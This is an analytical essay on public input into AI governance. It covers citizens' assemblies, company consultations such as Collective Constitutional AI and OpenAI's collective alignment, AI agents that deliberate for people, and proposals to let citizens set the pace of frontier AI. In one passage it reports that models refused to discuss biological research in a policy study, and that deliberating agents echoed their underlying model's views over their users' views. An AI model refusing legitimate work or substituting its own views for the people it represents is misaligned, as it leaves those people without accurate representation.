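The public supplied the statements and the votes. Anthropic and CIP made nearly all the other choices:

- which people counted as the public, and how much they had to know about AI
- which website to use and which statements to start with
- which contributions were relevant
- how to measure consensus and how much of it to require
- how to merge and reword the successful statements
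- which prompts to use in training, and how much to reward harmlessness
- whether a commercial product would use any of it

To its credit, Anthropic published most of this list itself, along with its doubts. It thinks that using the same training prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles were irrelevant to those prompts. The researchers also made their work easier to check than most of the governments in earlier sections did, by releasing the anonymized votes. A critic can apply a different cut-off and see which principles would have passed.

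But outsiders cannot check the next step, training, because only Anthropic can retrain its models. The company said it was unsure whether the team could have done the training without close help from the method's inventors. An assembly that wrote principles for a frontier model would also have to rely on the developer to apply them and report honestly on the result.

Huang and colleagues worried about invoking "democratic legitimacy or public will" on behalf of a model's principles. They also stated that their project did not address public input into governance decisions, and that it could do harm if it distracted from such input or if people thought their method was suitable for it.

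### What later constitutions took from the exercise

The public's constitution had little effect on Anthropic's products. According to the *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), the company continued to use Constitutional AI for its Claude 3 models and added one principle from the public exercise, which encouraged respect for disability rights. Anthropic picked this principle from the public's 75, which was sensible because accessibility was one of the clearest gaps the public had found in the company's list.

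In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and very different constitution. It describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and it shapes Claude's behavior through training. Willison (2026) put its length at more than 35,000 tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models as co-authors of *Claude's Constitution* and thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers. Willison noted that two of the 15 reviewers named were Catholic clergymen.

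In August 2026, Landemore objected in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Anthropic had consulted the model and a handful of experts but not the tens of millions of people who talk to it. She argued that the 2023 exercise proved that public input is feasible and can improve a model, and that Anthropic lacks the will to use it. There may also be a practical reason, since a vote on one-line rules is hard to incorporate into a long essay about character. Still, Anthropic could have shown a draft to a random sample of the public and published their objections, and it could do so for the next revision.

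### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 with its Democratic Inputs to AI program, which funded 10 outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public views on the use of AI. Because each team built its own prototype, the program could not produce a single verdict for the company to follow. Landemore, who advised the program, says it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support."

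OpenAI's later exercises concerned its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. While preparing an early 2025 version, the company ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. That August, it reported on a larger effort in *Collective alignment* (2025). It reasoned that no single person or institution should define ideal behavior for everyone, and that a model's default settings are influential because so many people use them.

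OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own languages. Each person looked at between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. One request was about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. In another, a manager who thought women too emotional to lead wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. Participants also rated criteria for a good response and could add their own. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

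To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses based on its interpretation of the document. The model's rankings matched people's about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, which may have made its rankings match people's for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. The company says this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the document.

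OpenAI then looked for ways to bring the document closer to participants' views. In one approach, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it matched those views better. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted a chatbot to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but reading every explanation would be impossible for a researcher with a million participants.

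The proposals went to an internal review, which decided what to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarizes the results:

- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of individually targeted persuasion on a large scale.
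- It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants also supported, until it had done more research and product work.

These decisions are defensible, because someone who ranks four responses to one request has little reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends ten million such requests. OpenAI makes the same point, noting that participants judged each case in isolation. But of the changes on this list, the company adopted only a clarification and rejected or postponed the two that would have altered its policy. It had also said that public input was least likely to change the document's most authoritative rules.

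Participants worked alone and gave their views once, so the exercise could not show whether discussion would have changed their minds. OpenAI also did not ask them afterward whether its proposals matched what they had meant. The company acknowledges both problems and adds that a largely automated process may not give its rules enough legitimacy.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) followed up in *CoVal* by turning the participants' criteria into a score for each response. They asked 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, to rank new responses to 140 of the requests. People preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This tested whether the criteria could predict preferences, not whether anyone had changed their mind. The researchers released the data, repeatedly noting that the criteria reflect the participants'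 views and not OpenAI's. That disclaimer is reasonable for a dataset that includes advice the company rejects, but it also makes clear that the answers do not commit the company to anything.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company says it has made many changes in response to public feedback. It also distinguishes the Model Spec from its Preparedness Framework, which deals with dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. The thousand participants worked on the Model Spec, which is about how a model should answer questions, but the Preparedness Framework is much closer to the decision about whether the model is safe enough to release.

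### Meta's forums and a forum for several companies

Participants in Meta's exercises could talk to each other, unlike those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In 2022 Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team on a Community Forum about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries deliberated online in small groups. In 2023 and 2024 Meta held two more forums, on generative AI, each with over 1,000 participants from several countries. Participants considered how clearly chatbots should disclose what they are, how they should handle cultural differences and how long companies should keep users' data.

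The forums were deliberative polls, so they could measure changes of opinion. Their size also reduces sampling error, but less so within each country. If the 6,500 participants were spread evenly over the 32 countries, each country would have about 200. On an evenly divided question, the result from a random sample of that size has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to show national opinion broadly but not to settle a close vote.

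Landemore considers the 2022 forum proof that public deliberation can work on a large scale, and she wants Meta to turn its forums into a permanent institution. But she names no product or policy that Meta changed because of the forums, and she calls the two forums on generative AI "one-off pilots measuring sentiment." If participants never learn whether the company acted on their conclusions, they have little reason to prepare as carefully next time. The Korean research on credible promises suggests that the quality of the discussion could also suffer.

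The Stanford lab's forums on AI agents involve several companies. An agent carries out tasks for its user instead of just answering questions, so people need to decide how much it may do without asking them first. A company would find it harder to choose a flattering question in a shared forum than in its own, and competitors cannot easily dismiss the answer as another company's publicity. A shared forum could also help companies jointly adopt a safeguard that makes agents slower or less convenient, which none of them would want to do alone. But companies that profit from agents share an interest in discussing how to design them rather than whether to sell them, and adding more companies does not remove that interest.

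### Interviews with 81,000 users

In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week. They came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. The interviewer asked, among other things, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. No citizens' assembly could reach so many people so quickly, and an interview, unlike an ordinary questionnaire, can follow up on unexpected answers.

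The size of the group does not make it representative. The interviews covered people who already used Claude and probably left out most of those who distrust AI, cannot afford it or have lost work to it. Like an ordinary poll, the interviews also could not show what people would think after studying and discussing the issues.

It is also unclear what Anthropic changed as a result. According to Landemore, the new constitution that followed in January 2026 took no input from ordinary users. The company may well have used the interviews as market research to improve its products, but that doesn't transfer power to the people interviewed.

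### What a company gains by choosing the question

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked groups of citizens how a chatbot should talk, what it should refuse to do and how the companies should treat people's data. None is known to have asked them whether to release a model, delay it or pause development.

The companies have respectable reasons for asking the public about model behavior. Members of the public know better than engineers whether a chatbot is condescending to people like them, but they have no such advantage in judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. In its policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic argued that public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design, adapt models to particular communities and make their values easier to see. All these benefits come from asking about behavior. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also presented their exercises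 as early experiments, and it makes sense to try a new method where mistakes do little damage.

Companies also benefit from choosing the question in ways they do not advertise. A more balanced tone on politics costs a developer almost nothing, while a six-month delay could cost it billions of dollars and let competitors catch up. If the company asks only about tone, it can follow the public's advice and get credit for listening without risking its main interests. It can also describe any advice it dislikes as needing more research. Such an exercise cannot show whether the company would obey the public when doing so was expensive. The governor of Jeju overruled his panel when its verdict would have been expensive to follow.

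People who write rules for a chatbot must also accept, for the purposes of the exercise, that it will exist. A juror in Brussels objected to a similar assumption. Anthropic's participants could vote for an AI that doesn't threaten humanity, but they had no way to oppose building one that might. If the company later cited their votes as public support for its plans, it would be claiming approval they had not given.

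OpenAI overruled its participants and refused to allow more tailored political content, partly because the harm would fall on people outside the conversation, whom the participants had not been thinking about. Most of the people put at risk by the release of a dangerous model are also outsiders, neither customers nor shareholders, and a company under pressure to launch may neglect them just as easily as a participant ranking four responses. This is an argument for including outsiders in release decisions, which the companies have so far made without them.

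Such an exercise would be more credible if its sponsor promised in advance to act on the result, as happened in South Korea and Snohomish. Anthropic told its participants in 2023 that it would use their rules to instruct a chatbot. It did so in a research model, but the promise did not cover the products it sells.

A company could take a harder question to the public without giving up control. OpenAI, for example, could have run a deliberative poll on GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding not to launch it. Participants could have studied the test results, questioned the researchers and said what evidence would justify a release. An unwelcome answer would then have done the company little harm, and the public would have learned whether ordinary people can understand a frontier model's safety tests.

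## Whether deliberation can keep up with AI decisions

A deliberative poll on GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed a weekend of discussion and probably at least five weeks of preparation. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic release about two flagship models in five weeks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Organizers of assemblies and polls could try to save time by keeping a panel on call, agreeing on conditions in advance, reviewing models after release or letting AI do some of the deliberating.

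### Months of preparation for a few days of talk

A 2020 OECD study covers 289 mini-publics. Česnulaitytė's chapter, *Models of representative deliberative processes*, gives average meeting times for each format. In another chapter, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report that, among cases with known preparation times, 98 percent took at least five weeks to prepare before the first meeting and 48 percent took at least 12. The totals below combine preparation and meeting times.

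| Format | Days of meetings | First to last meeting | Total with 5 weeks of preparation | Total with 12 weeks of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 18.8 | 47 weeks | 52 weeks | 59 weeks |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 4.1 | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Deliberative poll | 1.6 | under a week | about 5 weeks | about 12 weeks |

The average for assemblies comes from only six cases, mostly on large constitutional questions, so an assembly on one AI model could be much shorter. A British standard published by the charity Involve requires at least 30 hours over four days and recommends 45. South Korea took just under four months to decide whether to finish building the Shin-Gori 5 and 6 nuclear reactors.

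Meetings take up little of this time. A jury that takes 17 weeks meets on about four days, and organizers spend most of the rest sending invitations, waiting for replies, finding witnesses and writing briefing materials. They could do some of this work faster, but the gaps between meetings are useful. Members often discover on the first weekend that they need more information or another expert, and organizers need time to arrange this.

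### A new flagship every 19 days

Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six between January 1 and September 22, 2026, a combined average of one every 19 days, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). Chinese developers released at least 28 more. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all launched models within three days in early September. At that rate of one flagship every 19 days, Anthropic and OpenAI would release about six during a 17-week jury and more than 20 during a 59-week assembly.

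Not every release needs a public decision. Claude Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5, and part of its appeal was a 40 percent lower price. Citizens could ignore such updates and consider only models with clearly greater abilities. But someone would have to decide which models qualified, and the developer would usually know a model's abilities before anyone else.

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reprint a checklist from the Kettering Foundation, an American research foundation, under which an issue is unsuitable for public deliberation if it is purely technical, needs only a yes or no, or requires an immediate response. A decision on whether to release an AI model can seem to be all three. The South Korean and South Australian panels answered yes-or-no questions clearly, so the checklist is too strict on that point, but its objection to urgent decisions is harder to dismiss.

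### What a 60- to 90-day wait would allow

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the suggested wait as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially," which a qualified agency could increase substantially.

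A quickly prepared deliberative poll would fit into 60 days. Ninety days would be enough for a poll with 12 weeks of preparation or a jury with five weeks of preparation. An average assembly would take much longer than 90 days.

However, the wait restricts only research. A company could release the model to the public on the first day and still obey the rule, unless the government used the separate power to block releases that Amodei also proposes. A panel that met during the wait would therefore be deciding whether the model could help build its successor. That may be the more important decision, but it is harder to explain to people who think of AI as a chatbot. Amodei would also give an agency the power to extend the wait, and he considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

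The wait would not slow the field by much either. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applied the wait to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, because companies kept doing research with their previous best AI. Lifland, a member of the group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that a panel could have time to consider each major model without slowing the technology much.

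Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate for safety. Fourteen days is also too short to recruit a random sample by post, but an existing panel could meet for a weekend.

### A panel on call

Toronto has tried something similar for urban planning. Its Planning Review Panel had 28 randomly selected residents, who trained for four days and held 11 full-day meetings between 2015 and 2017. The city then drew new members for another two years. A standing panel doesn't have to be set up again each time, which also saves money, as Mehr Demokratie's *How to use citizens' assemblies permanently* points out.

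An AI panel would be much busier, meeting about 38 times in two years if it spent one day on each flagship model from OpenAI and Anthropic. A separate group could instead choose its cases, as in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, where a standing council of 24 citizens sets the agenda and starts citizens' panels on particular subjects.

Familiarity also has drawbacks. After two years of briefings, members may know far more than the public and have absorbed the outlook of the people who briefed them. Companies would also know whom to lobby. And a panel of 28 could easily be unrepresentative of the public by chance.

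A larger pool would solve some of these problems. A government could train 1,000 randomly selected people in the basics of AI, then draw 99 of them whenever a case arose. Lobbyists would not know the names in advance, and organizers could skip the mailing and the introductory lessons. But 1,000 people would have to keep weekends free for a summons that might never come, which would probably increase self-selection.

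### Conditions agreed in advance

Citizens could also deliberate before there is a model to judge. An assembly might spend six months deciding what evidence should permit a release or require a pause, and technical auditors could then check a new model against those conditions in days. Setting conditions also suits deliberation better than a yes-or-no question does, because members can weigh risks against benefits and draft their own answer.

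Writing the conditions for a pause or shutdown is difficult. In Snohomish County, members could not agree whether an error rate of 5 or 15 percent should shut a system down. Thresholds based on test scores also go out of date quickly. When ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, appeared in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.37 percent, according to 新智元. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard version. If an assembly had chosen 50 percent in March as a distant warning sign, its pause would have been triggered within six months, perhaps without its members thinking the model especially dangerous.

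Conditions about harm, such as "no meaningful help in making a biological weapon," would last longer, but auditors would have to interpret them and would gain much of the power meant for the citizens. Few such auditors exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a proposal by OpenAI, concludes that policymakers and others have yet to create most of what the proposed system needs, including definitions of thresholds and institutions to assess models. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block a release. Citizens' conditions would have more force under Anthropic's rival plan, which would let the government block or reverse a release.

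Fudan University describes a proposed pause of the whole field that would take effect only if frontier laboratories in several countries stopped together and others could verify that they had. A citizens' assembly could endorse those terms in advance.

### Judging a model after its release

A company could release a model first and let a jury review it afterward. This suits mistakes that people can correct, such as a chatbot giving poor medical advice, but a later review can't undo the publication of model weights or an attack that has already happened.

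Reviewers might also find that most users had switched to another model. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*, reports data from Vercel, a company that runs software for web developers, which suggest that models have a half-life of six weeks. If use kept halving at that rate, less than a third would remain when a 10-week jury reported and about a seventh after 17 weeks. Ordinary users may switch more slowly than developers do. Still, a late verdict would probably matter most as a rule for the next model.

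### The Habermas Machine

AI-assisted deliberation tries to make citizens' discussions faster or larger. The best-known early system is the Habermas Machine (2024). People write down their opinions, and a language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept. Participants criticize the drafts, and the model uses their criticism to write new ones. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in a large British study rated the system's statements above those of human mediators.

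The Habermas Machine saves a human mediator's time, but participants still have to write, read and respond. It also doesn't teach them how a frontier model works. More recent systems save participants' time by having AI agents deliberate for them.

### Agents that speak for people

In November 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested such agents on questions of AI policy (Anthis, Burke et al., 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). Each agent interviews a person about the topic, then discusses it with other people's agents, sending one message per round. Another AI, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion continues.

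In the first 1,000 discussions, the agents represented invented people and wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. Some of the ideas were interesting, such as protecting agents that report another agent's misconduct. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, which would be suspicious in a group of real people discussing AI.

To create real conflict, the researchers had agents divide a budget among four priorities. They measured an agent's influence by how close the group's budget came to what the person it represented wanted:

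similarity = 100 − ½ × (|*p*₁ − *g*₁| + |*p*₂ − *g*₂| + |*p*₃ − *g*₃| + |*p*₄ − *g*₄|)

Here *p* is the percentage the person would give each priority and *g* is the percentage the group gives it. If a person wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group settles on 25 percent for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 discussions, again with invented people, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Asking for specific numbers also helped, though exaggerating them helped less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did those running on Claude Opus 5, while those running on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent argued analytically or with personal stories made no significant difference.

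The researchers lost another 53 discussions because the models refused to talk about biological research, which an assembly on a frontier model might need to discuss.

### What 746 people thought of their agents

The researchers then recruited American adults online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each of the 746 participants in the final analysis tried three ways of setting an AI safety budget, in random order.

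| Process | The participant's role | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued in person with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, then an agent argued for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one model wrote the policy | 6.1 |

Most people preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues emphasize that agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire after each process. When people compared all three processes on the 10-point scale in the table, agents closed only about half the gap. The agents did better on fairness, where their ratings did not differ significantly from those of direct discussion.

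The "direct discussion" included only one human, so the experiment did not compare agents with anything like a citizens' assembly. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, people split evenly between joining it and sending an agent.

Participants generally said that their agents had represented them accurately, but one felt that the agent "was steamrolled," and 80 percent were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system. People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after arguing directly and 13.9 after sending an agent. The difference is small, and changing one's mind is not always an improvement, but people who miss a debate have less chance to learn from it.

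### Habermolt and the sameness of agents

Habermolt, a public website, lets AI agents join debates without asking their users each time. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes and regularly looks for discussions where it judges that it has enough information about the user to contribute. It writes an opinion, may propose a joint statement and ranks everyone's proposals. The site picks a winner by comparing the proposals in pairs, and recalculates the result whenever a ranking changes. Users get a weekly email showing something their agent has done, which they can correct or withdraw. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

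This is fast, but the agents' opinions were similar. Low and colleagues measured how similar opinions in the same debate were, on a scale where 1 means that two texts match in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is." Longer notes about the user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

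The agents may have expressed the underlying model's views instead of their users'. The size of the gap is uncertain, because only 33 of the opinions followed a topic interview and people willing to give one may differ from other users. But if interviews would fix the problem, they would also use up some of the time the agents were meant to save.

### Getting losers to accept a result

In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Ravi and colleagues used AI to help people accept decisions they disliked. Their 181 American participants voted on three proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage. Some had first given a 45-minute interview to an AI with a synthetic voice. Some also saw a map of other people's predicted positions and could click on it to hear those people describe their lives. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

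Seeing the map raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, though this result is less certain (*p* = 0.06). The interview alone made people feel more heard but had little effect on trust. The map raised trust much less among people who had given an interview, perhaps because they felt more invested in the result.

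The decisions were not real. The researchers chose which people appeared on the map to make each decision look like the majority's choice, so supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. This was a sensible way to ensure that every participant lost, but it also means that the map increased trust in results the researchers had fixed in advance. Some participants suspected that the percentages "were not real," and one became convinced that the profiles were genuine after hearing a recording of their own voice. A company could use the same technique to make an unpopular release look like the public's choice.

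### Who shapes the result

The trials give some evidence that models pull discussions toward their own values. Habermolt's agents wrote similar opinions for different people, and Google DeepMind's agents agreed immediately when they had no budget to divide. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted toward the model's leanings as they debated. If most citizens' agents ran on one company's model, that company's training choices could influence the verdict without anyone intending it.

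Prompting creates another inequality, because a lobby group could teach its supporters to demand long-winded, stubborn agents while other people kept the default settings. Human assemblies have talkative and stubborn members too, however, and high-status people often speak more. Software can correct some of this more easily than a facilitator can, by giving every agent the same word limit and shuffling the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest a budget of speaking turns but have not tested one.

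The conflict of interest is harder to fix. In the experiment with people, Google DeepMind used its own Gemini models to test agents for AI policy, and Google sells frontier models that such a policy might restrict. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the researchers were open about the risks they found. But an assembly considering a Google release should not depend on Google's software to summarize the case against that release.

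Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that AI laboratories and a few technology firms control most AI tools for deliberation, and that public bodies lack the staff to check them. Automated summaries can also lose minority views. If 200 of 10,000 comments raise a problem in one immigrant neighborhood, a summary may fold them into a vague category or drop them. Weinberg recommends publicly governed, open-source platforms, independent audits, and a ban on tools that preserve rare opinions less well than human summarizers do. These measures would help, but governments would need time to introduce them.

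### What the trials measured

The experiments measured satisfaction, trust and perceived fairness, and Habermolt's researchers measured how varied the opinions were. These measures help assess perceived legitimacy. None of the trials tested whether the results were wiser than those of an ordinary assembly, and none could establish a right to bind people who had not taken part. In the Google DeepMind study, participants divided money that would not actually be spent.

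Agents could in theory change the argument about authority. If every adult had one, there would be no need for a sample, and the process would resemble a referendum more than a lottery. But people would have to authorize their agents, know what the agents were agreeing to and be able to overrule them in time. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss confidential company information. People could not then check their own agent's reasons, and would have to defer to it almost as blindly as Lafont says outsiders must defer to an assembly.

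Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, also object to such agents because, they argue, assemblies teach people to listen, reason and live with disagreement, and these abilities weaken when software does these things for them. They prefer AI that translates speech live, turns long briefing packs into podcasts or videos, sorts members' questions for experts and points out objections the group has ignored. These tools could shorten the preparation for an AI jury, though members would still need time to answer the invitation and free up a weekend.

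## Proposals to let citizens set the pace of frontier AI

Most plans for citizens to govern frontier AI would give them less power than the titles suggest. Only a few concern the speed of development, and those differ on whether citizens should choose the speed, set conditions for it or check that companies keep to it.

### A global assembly and a faster substitute

In an early proposal, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) called for people to deliberate in person in as many countries as possible, with a global citizens' assembly at the end and, ideally, local referendums alongside it. They pointed to a worldwide tradition of public participation that includes New England town meetings and Brazilian participatory budgeting. But anyone in town can attend a town meeting, so the tradition is good evidence that ordinary people can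 govern but weaker evidence that a randomly chosen few can govern for everyone else.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, described a similar design in remarks on the website of Tang's former ministry, moda. Randomly selected assemblies would reach a considered agreement, local venues would gather knowledge from people the lottery had left out, and a third part would use more direct democracy. Tang called the assemblies' consensus "provably scale-free," because 1,000 people tend to agree on the same thing as 10,000 or 100,000. This is roughly right if the draw is fair, but a bigger sample does not correct self-selection.

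By August 2026 Landemore still preferred a process lasting several years but feared there was no time for it. She proposed three tiers that could run at different speeds:

1. AI models consult a large part of humanity and, within months, draft a short statement of what people want AI to do and never do. The results are also broken down by region, so that disagreements stay visible.
2. People deliberate with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct or replace the draft.
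3. Local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, send their results to a global assembly, which can ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

The AI companies would run the consultation, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users and no government can reach so many people at once. The United Nations would convene the final assembly and keep the companies from controlling the process they had started.

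No court could enforce the resulting "global constitution," so it would be advice, though with unusual moral weight. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite but many signatories violate daily. It would also address broader questions than a decision about one model. People in almost every country might agree that AI must never endanger humanity and still disagree about whether OpenAI should have released GPT-6.1 Astra.

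Landemore admits that a draft based on an unrepresentative group of users would have limited legitimacy. She argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion rather than discarding the constitutions. But those generations had a century or more to do so, while people left out of an AI consultation may have to live with irreversible decisions within a few years. Those left out would include nearly everyone in mainland China, where none of the three services is officially available.

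The software could also distort the answers. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or individualist than any of those societies. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they took and dropped, but acknowledges that a few companies would still control all the models.

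### Templates, campaigns and public buy-in

By 2024, Connected by Data, the campaign group behind the British People's Panel, had five templates for a global discussion of AI. Its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes one in which partners hold dialogues, a global report combines the findings, and the partners then press for change locally. Another would use digital platforms to collect input for industry and policymakers. The cheapest is probably a commissioning body, which, like the other two, would produce advice. It would pay existing assemblies to take up AI. A standing assembly on climate change, for example, could consider AI's effects on the environment.

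The same group is the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance." Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper, held events in Geneva and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum. In September it planned workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. A place in the UN dialogue would let citizens speak to many governments at once, but the dialogue cannot order a company to stop a training run.

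In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Alice Siu (2025), the associate director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, objects that small groups write the rules for AI behavior behind closed doors. She is concerned more with how models behave, the subject of the exercises that Meta and OpenAI have run, than with how fast companies build them.

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* goes further and proposes that citizens' juries, working in parallel, oversee artificial general intelligence. It argues that random panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with the technology, although recruiting and briefing them has usually taken months. It also says that more than 60 percent of the French climate convention's proposals are now in force. That figure is hard to reconcile with another count, in which the government rejected 53 percent of them, and anyone hoping to give juries real power should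 use the less favorable count.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* would give the public the most power. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the statement in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. If a government adopted the statement as law, the public could keep the ban in place by withholding support. The statement doesn't specify how to measure that support. An ordinary poll would be quick but shallow, and a referendum would cover only one country. A deliberative poll might fit best, because people would have to consider what superintelligence is before endorsing or rejecting it.

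### A witness to the slowdown

Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, eleven days after Amodei called for slower progress, proposed a different role for citizens. They argue that AI companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because American companies are competing with each other and the United States is competing with China. The fear that China will win gives every American company an excuse to keep going.

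Landemore and Tang think the races between companies and between governments would ease if each competitor could see the others holding back. This requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories with employee-level access, which would provide some verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a favorable report would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

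A citizens' assembly has more to justify if it chooses the pace of frontier AI development than if it only reports whether companies are keeping to a pace they have agreed on, because choosing the pace requires a right to command them.

| Plan | What citizens would do | Place on the ladder of powers |
|---|---|---|
| Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) | Deliberate in many countries, then in a global assembly | Advice, or a referendum where a country holds one |
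| Connected by Data's templates (2024) | Hold dialogues and give input to industry and policymakers | Advice |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | Give or withhold strong public support for ending a ban | A veto if governments made it law, with no stated procedure |
| Landemore's three tiers (August 2026) | Write and revise a global constitution for AI | Advice with moral weight, plus some referendums |
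| Citizens' Track on AI (2026) | Take part in international talks | Advice |
| Landemore and Tang (September 2026) | Vouch for a shared slowdown | Monitoring, or a binding decision if they also set the pace |

### Whether the race is a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang's case rests on the claim that the competitors in the AI race would all prefer a shared slowdown, and race on only if they expect someone else to. They compare the race to Rousseau's *stag hunt*, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. All the hunters prefer a share of the stag, and leave only if they expect someone else to leave. In AI, the stag is the shared slowdown and the hare is the lead that a company or country gains by racing on.

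Some invented numbers make the claim testable. The table gives the value of each outcome to one laboratory.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory paces | 4 | 0 |
| Laboratory races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival will pace. Pacing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is at least as good when

4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 2/3.

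If a laboratory thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will pace, it will race, even though it would prefer that both pace. If a witness convinces it that the chance is 80 percent, it will pace too. Nobody has to threaten it, so Landemore and Tang describe the solution as assurance rather than coercion.

The more competitors a laboratory has, the more it must trust each one to slow down. Suppose it has five rivals that decide independently, and the slowdown fails if any of them races. For a two-thirds chance that all five slow down, each must be about 92 percent likely to do so.

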